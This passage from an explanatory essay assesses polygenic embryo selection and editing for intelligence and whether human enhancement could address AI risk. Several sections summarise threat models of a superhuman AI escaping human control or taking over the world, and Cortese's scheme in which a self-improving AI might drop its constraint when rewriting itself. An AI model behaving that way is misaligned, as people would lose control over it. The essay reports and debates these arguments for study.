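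The two papers mostly agree about the mathematics, although people often cite them against each other. Shulman and Bostrom calculated the gain from selecting among ten embryos with a nearly perfect score, while Karavani's team used the score available in 2019 and the five embryos from an ordinary IVF cycle. Karavani's team also estimated that a study of ten million people could raise the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points. Reaching Shulman and Bostrom's figure would be harder, because much of the genetic variation in intelligence seems to involve rare variants that the usual studies miss.

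Any one child's result may also be far from the average gain. Suppose two average parents use a score that explains 15% of the variance to choose among ten embryos. Under generous assumptions about how much the parents' own abilities add to the prediction, Karavani's team expected the child to have an IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125. The child would have roughly a one in four chance of being below the population average.

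They illustrated the same problem with height data from 28 real families, which had nearly ten adult children each on average. Scores predict height much more accurately than intelligence. Even so, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five families that child was shorter than the siblings' average. Choosing by score would probably have given parents a taller child than choosing at random, but with a considerable chance of disappointment.

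Losses during IVF reduce the gain further. By age forty, about 60% of a woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, so ten embryos may leave only four to choose from. The best embryo may also fail to implant. With five embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the expected advantage is 3.9 points for the highest scorer but only 1.7 for the runner-up. Using data from two groups of IVF patients and the best score available in 2016, Branwen estimated realistic gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points, compared with about 3 points for a choice among ten embryos without these losses. Better scores have raised the expected gain since then, but the losses in IVF remain.

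These gains are also small for society as a whole. Branwen doubted that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF. If 10% of children gained 5 points each, the national average would rise by half a point, about as much as it rose every two years for much of the twentieth century. The effect is more noticeable at the top of the range. Raising a group's average by 5 points would increase the share with an IQ above 145 from about 1.4 to 3.8 in a thousand if the spread stayed the same, though these people would still be within the existing human range.

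### What the companies claim

*How to Make Superbabies* reports that Heliospect, a company that quietly began offering selection for intelligence around 2023, could raise a child's expected IQ by about 3 to 7 points. The essay estimates gains of 2 points for the best of two embryos, 6 for the best of ten and 10.5 for the best of a hundred. By the formula, these gains imply a spread of about 4 points in siblings' predicted IQ, which requires a score that explains roughly 14% of the variance in IQ. With that spread, a gain of 3 to 7 points would require choosing among about three to fifteen embryos. Heliospect's claim is therefore not wildly implausible, but it needs a score that explains about three times as much variance as the one Karavani's team used.

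The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a prominent critic, reaches almost the same number for ten embryos but regards it as a ceiling. In his newsletter article *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he calculates a gain of 6 IQ points, or about ten months of schooling if parents select for education instead. He assumes the best predictor that this kind of study could produce. For IQ scores available in 2022, he gives a much lower accuracy of 4.9%, at which the formula gives about 3.6 points. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether companies already have scores close to the best possible, and resolving it requires checking how well those scores predict differences between siblings.

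*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why testing a genetic score on unrelated people isn't enough. The score may predict well partly because it identifies families or ethnic groups that do well for social reasons. Educated parents, for example, pass on their genes but also fill the house with books. All their embryos would grow up in that same house, so this part of the score is useless for choosing among them. Researchers remove it by checking whether, in pairs of adult siblings, the one with the higher score does better. If a fifth of the predicted difference disappeared in such a test, an expected gain of 5 points would fall to 4.

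Sibling tests are the best evidence anyone can get soon, because a direct test would have to follow selected embryos into adulthood. Branwen dates the birth of the first baby chosen with polygenic scores to mid-2020, so that child was only about six in 2026. A 2025 review, *Foretelling the Future*, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling, not clinical outcomes.

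Recent research on disease gives some idea of how much scores add in practice. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* applied breast cancer scores to families and embryos and found that differences between embryos were usually modest. The embryo chosen by score and the one that looked healthiest, which is ordinarily chosen, typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. The researchers could not tell whether this would affect a child's health, and they advised against routine use of polygenic screening on its own. Intelligence is a different trait, but selecting for it is also limited by having few embryos and by weaker prediction within families.

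When Karavani's team reviewed the law in 2019, US clinics could offer selection for traits such as IQ without specific regulation. China and Israel did not permit selection for traits, and most European countries allowed embryo testing only when the risk of serious disease was high. The team suggested regulators should at least oversee what companies advertise.

### Ancestry and trade-offs

Most people in the large genetic studies have European ancestry, and scores based on these studies are less accurate for everyone else. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that a score predicts best in populations like the one that supplied the data. Part of the reason is that most variants in a score are only near a variant that has a real effect, and in another population the two may be inherited together less reliably. Environments also differ, so the same variant may matter more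 in one country than in another.

If a score explains 10% of the variance among people of European ancestry but 2.5% among people with a couple's background, the formula gives that couple an expected gain from ten embryos of about 2.6 points, instead of about 5. They would pay the same price for about half the benefit, and their report would probably look just as precise. Larger studies of other populations would reduce this inequality.

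Trade-offs between traits are harder to eliminate, because many variants affect more than one trait. Variants associated with higher IQ tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. But Karavani's team reports that they also go with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, so selecting for IQ alone would raise those risks somewhat. The team cites dairy cattle and broiler chickens, whose health suffered when breeders selected for milk and growth.

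*How to Make Superbabies* replies that breeders cared about health only when it affected profits, whereas parents would care about it a great deal. It adds that most diseases have genetic correlations between 0 and 5%, and that most of these are positive, so reducing the risk of one disease usually reduces the others slightly. This is a reasonable answer for the small gains possible now, since a child who gains 5 points will have only a slightly different predisposition to autism. It is less reassuring for repeated selection, because if the side effects grew in proportion, a gain of 65 points would change that predisposition thirteen times as much.

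Parents can also select for several traits at once, but each trait then improves less. With *T* unrelated traits of equal weight, the gain in each is 1/√*T* of what it would have been alone. Selecting for four traits halves the gain in each, so the 5 points of IQ become 2.5. Branwen still prefers this approach, because four half-sized gains add up to twice the benefit of one full gain and parents can give weight to avoiding harm. But the advertised gain in intelligence and reductions in disease usually can't all apply to the same embryo.

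### Where embryo editing stands

Selection can use only the variants the parents have, in the combinations that chance produces. Editing could in principle add whichever variants seem best. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that 500 edits would raise IQ by about 50 points, compared with about 12 from choosing the best of 500 embryos. Its author thinks that with 300 edits and genetic data from a million people who had taken IQ tests, scientists could create someone with a greater predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived. He has a commercial interest in the technology, but he also explains why nobody can do this yet.

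The first difficulty with editing an embryo is time. A laboratory can inject CRISPR, a tool that cuts or changes DNA at a chosen place, into a newly fertilised egg, but all the edits need to happen before the first cell division. Otherwise, some of the embryo's cells will have them and others won't, and testing a few cells won't show what is in the rest. Too much editing material kills the cell, and the author thinks five edits may be about the limit. His estimate works out at an average of 0.1 IQ points per edit, so five edits would add about half a point, or somewhat more if they targeted the variants with the largest effects. For intelligence, editing an embryo directly is currently worse than choosing among five embryos.

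Editing stem cells would allow more time, because a laboratory could make a few changes, check them, discard damaged cells and continue. But stem cells grown outside an embryo normally lose the ability to form a whole organism. In December 2023 Sergiy Velychko and colleagues described a way to make stem cells that seem to keep this ability. Researchers have not yet shown that the method works well enough in primates to produce healthy offspring, which is a minimum requirement for trying it in people.

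Even with perfect tools, gene editing would require knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can use a marker that usually accompanies the causal variant, because both are already present in the embryo, but changing only the marker would have no effect. Branwen lists this as a major disadvantage of editing, and it is why better predictions of intelligence don't automatically make intelligence easier to engineer.

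The only known children from edited embryos are three whom He Jiankui created in China, the first in 2018. He tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling one gene. *How to Make Superbabies* describes all three as healthy six years later, but that is not much evidence about long-term safety. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years.

Most countries with relevant rules forbid anyone to repeat the attempt. In a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. China made this a crime in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. British law bars clinics from implanting embryos with altered nuclear DNA. Since late 2015, the US Congress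 has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to implant an edited embryo. This amounts to a ban, because a trial would need the agency's permission. In May 2025, three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

Laboratory research on embryos is still legal in several of these places, including Britain, where it requires a licence. Scientists can therefore continue to make editing safer, and a future government could change the law. But as of 2026, editing embryos for intelligence is neither technically feasible on a useful scale nor legal in the countries best equipped to attempt it.

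### Bostrom's comparison with machines

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) recommends vigorously pursuing every promising way of improving human brains, including genetic selection. He nevertheless expects that in the longer run biological brains may no longer do most of the important thinking on Earth. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, similarly concludes that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, but that most paths probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end.

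Bostrom thinks machines could ultimately become more intelligent than biologically enhanced humans, partly because an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Machines may also have better ways of organising information and learning from it, which he considers harder to predict than the speed advantage but possibly more important. A copy of a machine intelligence starts with all the original's knowledge, while a genetically enhanced person would still have to learn everything from scratch.

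His other reason is that machines could go through each cycle of improvement faster than the last. A participant in the reading group asked whether Good's argument would work equally well for an "ultraintelligent person" who could design even better people. The two arguments do seem to have the same logical form. Another participant objected that an ultraintelligent wasp could outthink every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer, so being far more intelligent than one's own kind doesn't guarantee being able to create something better. This objection applies to Good's machine as well.

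The argument for people is also weak on timing. The forty-nine generations in Chalmers's example would take 1,225 years at twenty-five years each. Repeated selection in a laboratory could fit forty-nine rounds into about twenty-five years, if useful variation lasted that long. But the scientists choosing among the embryos would be no more intelligent in the last round than in the first, and would probably be using a score derived from the same ordinary people. The process would not become the self-improving loop that Good described until the resulting children had grown up and joined the work. Whether they would do so in time to influence the development of AI is a separate question.

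In 2009, Bostrom did not think human-level machines were imminent, and he avoided saying when they would arrive. His claim about the length of the cycle has since become easier to check. AI companies now release new models several times a year, while no child born from an embryo selected with a polygenic score has reached secondary school.

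## Making people smarter as an answer to the danger from AI

The slow pace of biology matters most to people who want smarter humans to protect everyone from AI. Some of them, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, once preferred to work on AI directly. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that tried for years to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. In 2008 he expected AI to arrive before any useful enhancement of humans. He now wants governments to stop AI development and use the time to make people smarter.

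### Yudkowsky's comparison in 2008

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) addressed readers who were nervous about AI and wanted to augment humans first. He told them to ask whether that order was possible before asking whether it was desirable, so that they wouldn't become attached to an option they didn't have.

Yudkowsky began with a deliberately extreme case, in which researchers emulate a whole brain and then upgrade it. They would need more computing power than the brain has, because simulating messy tissue accurately is wasteful. They would already have spent years studying detailed pictures of neural circuits, and to make the upgrade they would have to understand how those circuits produce intelligence. Anyone with that computing power and knowledge could have built an AI sooner. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to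 the size of a Boeing 747, when building the aeroplane would be easier.

That argument is weaker against drugs and genetic selection, which don't require a theory of how the brain works. Against these, Yudkowsky argued instead that raising an average person's IQ to 140 gives humanity nothing new, because such people already exist. Unless a technique produces someone more intelligent than anybody alive, he thought, it might be better to find an extremely clever person and put them to work on the problem. This ignores how many people a technique could enhance. If it produced thousands of people as able as today's best mathematicians, it wouldn't extend the human range, but many more people would be capable of working on a hard problem.

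Yudkowsky also thought enhancement could be dangerous. The parts of the brain evolved to work together within narrow limits, so large changes might drive a person insane. A malicious augmented human might also be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. But a kind person already has the moral complexity that an engineer would have to build into a machine.

He had considered both fields at the start of his career and chose AI, mainly because he didn't expect enhancement to arrive in time. He also refused to put off work on AI safety in the hope that augmented people would do it better. If they came first, little would be lost by having already started, but if AI came first, having waited could be fatal. He wasn't very confident about any of this, and said he might change jobs if someone found a technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

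In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky did not treat stopping AI as a serious option. He wrote that giving up a dangerous technology tends to require unanimous agreement, which he considered impossible to get. He therefore wanted the first superintelligence to be safe.

### Cortese's proposal to keep people level with AI

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, compared MIRI's plan to preventing nuclear weapons by building the first one and using it to threaten anybody else who tried. He wanted to prevent any mind from becoming much more intelligent than the others around it. His self-improving AI would therefore have to bring people along at every step:

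1. The AI sets the next level of intelligence that it wants to reach.
2. It designs a test, rather like the Turing test, of whether people are about as intelligent as it is at that level.
3. It finds a way to raise people to the same level by changing their nervous systems.
4. It moves on to the next level only after people have caught up.

Cortese admits that self-improvement would be harder for people than for the AI. A program can improve itself by rewriting a file, whereas a person needs to know which change to make and how to make it in living tissue. People would also want to change slowly enough to remain themselves, which might not matter to an AI.

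The AI would therefore spend most of its time waiting. If each round of human enhancement took ten years, five rounds would take fifty, and a rival AI that skipped this step would be far ahead by then. Cortese suggests international laws that treat self-improving AI as a potential weapon of mass destruction, but concedes that whoever built such an AI might become too powerful to punish.

Cortese's method still faces the problem of giving an AI goals that survive repeated self-modification, though he also claims to avoid it. The AI has to keep treating human enhancement as a necessary step each time it rewrites itself. And since Cortese considers it unethical to fix an AI's values in advance, he would have little reason to object if the AI dropped that step.

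### How a halt became the priority

By 2023 Yudkowsky had concluded that researchers would not solve the alignment problem in the next few years. In an interview that year he said a sane planet would shut down AI, except for AI that deals only with biology, and work on enhancing human intelligence. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to help, and he expected everyone to die.

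MIRI changed its strategy in the same year. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, lists three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and continued research. According to MIRI's newsletter, the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the goal more bluntly, as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

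None of these objectives is to make people smarter. According to a footnote in the strategy update, however, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather enhance people, for instance by uploading them, and let the smarter people work on alignment. So the halt was MIRI's official policy, but using it to enhance people was the view of its two leading thinkers. Uploading is a surprising example because Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that it would come after AI, so the example makes sense only if something stops AI first.

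Yudkowsky and Soares presented the case to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Their online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, calls augmentation the most promising of several strategies to pursue after a shutdown.

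Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible, but they think people are so far from solving it that feeling sure of a solution is poor evidence of having one, as it was for alchemists who believed they could make gold. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, so the world needs researchers who can tell beforehand whether an idea will work. Einstein did this with general relativity, which he worked out from slight evidence decades before satellite clocks confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising and would no longer be systematically overconfident.

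Einstein is weak evidence for this. He was right about general relativity, but he also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that failed. Greater intelligence may well produce better ideas without making people much better at recognising their bad ones.

AI companies often hope to have AI do the alignment research instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They consider augmented people safer because humans come "pre-aligned", sharing the same basic emotions and social motives.

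The supplement also acknowledges that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside AI development, because even brilliant researchers would need years or decades without an arms race. It says augmentation might not work at all. It invites people who dislike human enhancement to support the shutdown anyway and argue about enhancement later.

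Yudkowsky's priority therefore changed because he has given up hope of making AI safe in time, not because he has become more confident that biology will be fast. He still expects AI to win a race, but he now asks for the kind of worldwide agreement that he used to consider out of reach.

Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. The case for augmentation depends especially on that difficulty, because augmentation helps most if alignment is too hard for ordinary researchers but not for augmented ones. If ordinary researchers can align AI, they don't need augmented colleagues to do it. If the problem is too hard even for people smarter than Einstein, augmentation won't solve it, though such people might find better ways to keep dangerous AI from being built.

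### Benson-Tilsen's case for biology

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, before deciding that more resources for it would hardly help at present. He now promotes human intelligence amplification (HIA), the current name for projects to make people more intelligent. In March 2026 he proposed it in a forum post, *New cause area*, to the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good.

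His preferred method is reprogenetics, his term for technology that lets parents make genetic choices on behalf of their future children. He isn't a trained biologist, but he has surveyed the possible methods and thinks most are unpromising. His 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon gives the main reasons:

| Method | Benson-Tilsen's assessment |
|---|---|
| Reprogenetics | A clear route to large gains, but the children take 15 to 20 years to grow up |
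| Drugs, gene editing or cell transplants for adult brains | No clear route to large gains |
| Brain-computer interfaces | May need several increases in the number of electrodes, each taking years |
| Whole brain emulation | Would work, but is probably slower than reprogenetics and very dangerous |

The strong form of reprogenetics depends on techniques that aren't ready for use in people, such as making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

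A method for making adults smarter would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to find one if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without a project of that scale, he expects the search to take decades. Geneticists can learn which variants are associated with intelligence by studying people who are already alive, but someone who tries a new treatment on an adult might wait a year for one result, and practice at intelligence tests could distort that result. Animal experiments are little help because nobody knows how to measure the relevant kind of thinking in a chimpanzee. If finding a successful method took ten consecutive two-year experiments, it would arrive in 2046.

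Adult brains have also lost much of their flexibility, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach. But in a developing child, natural mechanisms may compensate for small disturbances.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that reprogenetics probably doesn't need to be tested from embryo to adult before people use it. That conclusion is more plausible for a child as gifted as the best living scientists than for one who is much more gifted. But Yudkowsky and Soares want people smarter than Einstein, and as a commenter on the *FAQ* objected, genetic effects may not keep adding up that far outside the ordinary range.

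Benson-Tilsen also argues that HIA is neglected. He asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up HIA. An early recruit can make a big difference to a small field, but only if the field can achieve something in time.

### Whether the children would grow up in time

If a strong method is ready in 2032 and the first children are born in 2033, they will be 25 in 2058. Benson-Tilsen allows for an earlier start, in 2053, because the mathematician John von Neumann was doing important work at about 20.

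Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 differ by more than a decade. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, before any of these children would be born. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with good forecasting records. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, when the children would be 17, and the median superforecaster in 2047, when they would be 14.

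The later dates are less discouraging than they look, because the experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at only 80%. Half of that chance falls before 2050, so their answers imply roughly a 60% chance that AGI will still not exist in 2050. But the institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is underestimating progress.

The forecasts are also about different kinds of AI. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus uses its own set of tests. Benson-Tilsen means an AI that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon afterwards. A system might meet one of the other definitions years before his.

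Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be more than 80% sure that it will. He thinks most of today's AI's ability comes from human-made training data, and that it still needs far more examples than a person does to learn something new, so its rapid progress doesn't show that researchers already have all the ideas they need. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, which isn't held back by a shortage of code.

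METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace on well-defined tasks, mostly by using AI, is some evidence against that last point. It isn't decisive, because Anthropic's models apparently still can't make the most important contributions by themselves. A commenter on the *FAQ* suggested a middle course, in which models from about 2031 learn to build their own successors but do it slowly.

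To show what a small chance of extra time is worth, Benson-Tilsen supposes that AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. If the chance is 5%, AGI is more likely than not within 14 years. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 0.95*ᵗ*. If speeding up HIA means that the world becomes safe in 40 years instead of 50, the gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived in between:

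0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 0.052

The gain is about five percentage points. At 10% a year it is still about one point. So a person can expect AGI soon and still see some value in a project that takes forty years.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AGI would be fatal, that smarter people would certainly make the world safe, and that the extra effort would save ten years. If the effort saved only one year, so that the world became safe in 49 years instead of 50, the gain at a 5% annual risk would fall to about 0.4 points. If smarter people also had only a one in five chance of success, the gain would fall to about 0.08 points. That may still be worth paying for, since 0.08% of eight billion people is about 6 million, but it is much less than five points.

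The table uses the same model to show how much a pause would change the chance that AGI still doesn't exist in 2058, counting from 2026. The last column assumes that governments stop all progress towards AGI in 2030 and that the halt holds.

| Yearly chance of AGI | AGI within 15 years | None by 2058 without a pause | None by 2058 with a pause from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 19% | 81% |
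| 10% | 79% | 3% | 66% |

With a pause, the children would probably grow up in time, but they would then have to do the research. If that took twenty years from 2058, the pause would have to last until 2078, or 48 years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force longer than that, since 1970, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since then. If one unsafe superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a pause on AI would have to hold without exceptions like these.

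Benson-Tilsen thinks a pause is the top priority, but that it would be wasted if nobody used it to find a lasting solution. He compares such a pause to bailing out a boat without repairing the hull. In his model, reaching safety a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer, so the choice depends on which is easier to achieve. Without a pause, most of reprogenetics' value in reducing the danger from AI depends on AGI arriving later than many forecasters expect.

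### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen states this objection at the start of *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), which argues that HIA would reduce the risk from AGI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the reasons to think it wouldn't. He leans towards thinking HIA would help but says he isn't sure.

One of his replies is that alignment depends on insight more than on money, so brilliant people should help it a great deal, whereas AI development has relied heavily on computing power, which another genius can't supply. But this reply conflicts with his argument about time. If AGI is still far off because researchers lack some important ideas, brilliant people might provide them. The longer AGI takes for that reason, the more likely enhanced people are to invent it.

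He also suggests that a credible plan to cure diseases and create abundance with smarter humans would weaken the case for building AGI, though he doesn't expect a large effect. A commenter on *New cause area* doubted it would have any effect, arguing that developers are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available sooner than human geniuses. That seems a more realistic account of the companies' motives.

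A pause would weaken the objection but not remove it. Laws would already restrict what a brilliant AI researcher could do, but someone much more intelligent might find a way to build AGI with less computing power, which would be harder for inspectors to detect.

Enhanced people might also have bad aims. Beren Millidge argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that a population of rapidly improving humans would be harder to align than AI. He adds that the biotechnology is still very far from use at scale.

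Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they want only modest enhancement, far short of superintelligence. They think the risk of a power grab is manageable if the people are already visibly altruistic, become more intelligent slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. These safeguards suit adults much better than embryos, because an organisation can choose an altruistic adult to enhance but can't tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic. With reprogenetics, the institution would have to select its researchers twenty years later, once the embryos had grown up, and the enhanced people it rejected would be just as intelligent as those it chose.

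Benson-Tilsen likewise doesn't assume that intelligence brings wisdom. He expects wisdom, creativity and persistence to be harder to increase, so he wants HIA available to many people, hoping that some will also happen to have these qualities. But a large programme would also increase the number of brilliant people who lack them. Another commenter proposed offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement, which raises the familiar problem of who defines moral improvement.

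### What the children would owe, and who could have them

If parents or governments created children in order to solve the alignment problem, the children might reasonably feel that somebody else had planned their lives. Habermas's objection to parents who choose a child's talents would apply more strongly, because all of humanity would be waiting for results.

Benson-Tilsen tries to avoid this with what he calls a "motivational firewall". He says openly that he works on reprogenetics because of AI, but the programme he wants society to adopt would serve parents who want healthy and capable children. Nobody would pressure them to choose intelligence, and he doesn't want a supposed benefit to humanity to justify interfering in people's reproductive choices.

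This is a good answer to the ethical objection, but it makes the plan less effective against AI. Suppose 10,000 enhanced children grow up free to do what they like and 1% choose to work on AI safety. The field gains 100 researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" to help the planet through the transition. Such a team is a more direct way to solve the problem, but if its members are engineered before birth, it is much harder to reconcile with their freedom.

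Unequal access could create another kind of danger. A commenter on *New cause area* imagined Bulgaria adopting enhancement while Romania bans it, and predicted that Bulgarians would come to look down on Romanians and treat them accordingly. They also argued that Benson-Tilsen's good intentions don't matter much, because he won't control the technology once it exists. Others thought the subject's association with eugenics would drive people away from effective altruism, whatever its supporters intended.

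Benson-Tilsen rejects eugenics, by which he means an ideology where someone in power decides which traits are good. He wants reprogenetics to be cheap, legal and equally accurate for people of every ancestry, and he would like a liberal democracy to develop it first. He also thinks enhanced children would vary so much that they wouldn't form a distinct group. That is probably true of their abilities, but people can discriminate by nationality or family background even when the groups overlap almost completely in ability. Lower prices would help more, though they wouldn't help people in a country that banned the technology.

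Cheaper measures could raise intelligence more evenly. One commenter claimed that a charity working to eliminate lead exposure can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the idea, if the figure is right, but replied that humanity especially needs more extremely intelligent people, and that removing lead works only once. His first reason fits the goal of protecting the world from AI, since a small number of exceptional scientists might be enough for that, but making enhancement fair would favour helping the people with the least.

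### Who is paying for it

Most of the visible money comes from investors. Vesoulis (2026) reports in *Unnatural Selection*, an article in the May issue of Mother Jones, that technologists and prominent Silicon Valley figures are funding startups that aim to optimise embryos genetically, mainly to prevent disease but also for traits such as intelligence. She connects this with the fear that advanced AI could act against human interests. She also covers the history of genetic selection, doubts about the science, and the worry that a few wealthy people will shape a technology that could create enhanced classes.

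Investors in these companies don't necessarily accept the argument about AI. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had backed Preventive, a startup that researches embryo editing. Preventive says its purpose is to prevent inherited disease. Such work can still help HIA because, as Benson-Tilsen points out, the technology for reducing disease is almost the same as that for raising intelligence, apart from the choice of genes.

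Charitable funding motivated by the AI argument seems scarce. When MIRI published its new strategy in January 2024, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the movement had funded no cognitive enhancement projects. Two years later, Benson-Tilsen was still asking for a few members of the movement to investigate whether the field deserved substantially more money. Yudkowsky and Soares offer to introduce interested funders to researchers and policymakers, but say they are not experts in the biotechnology.
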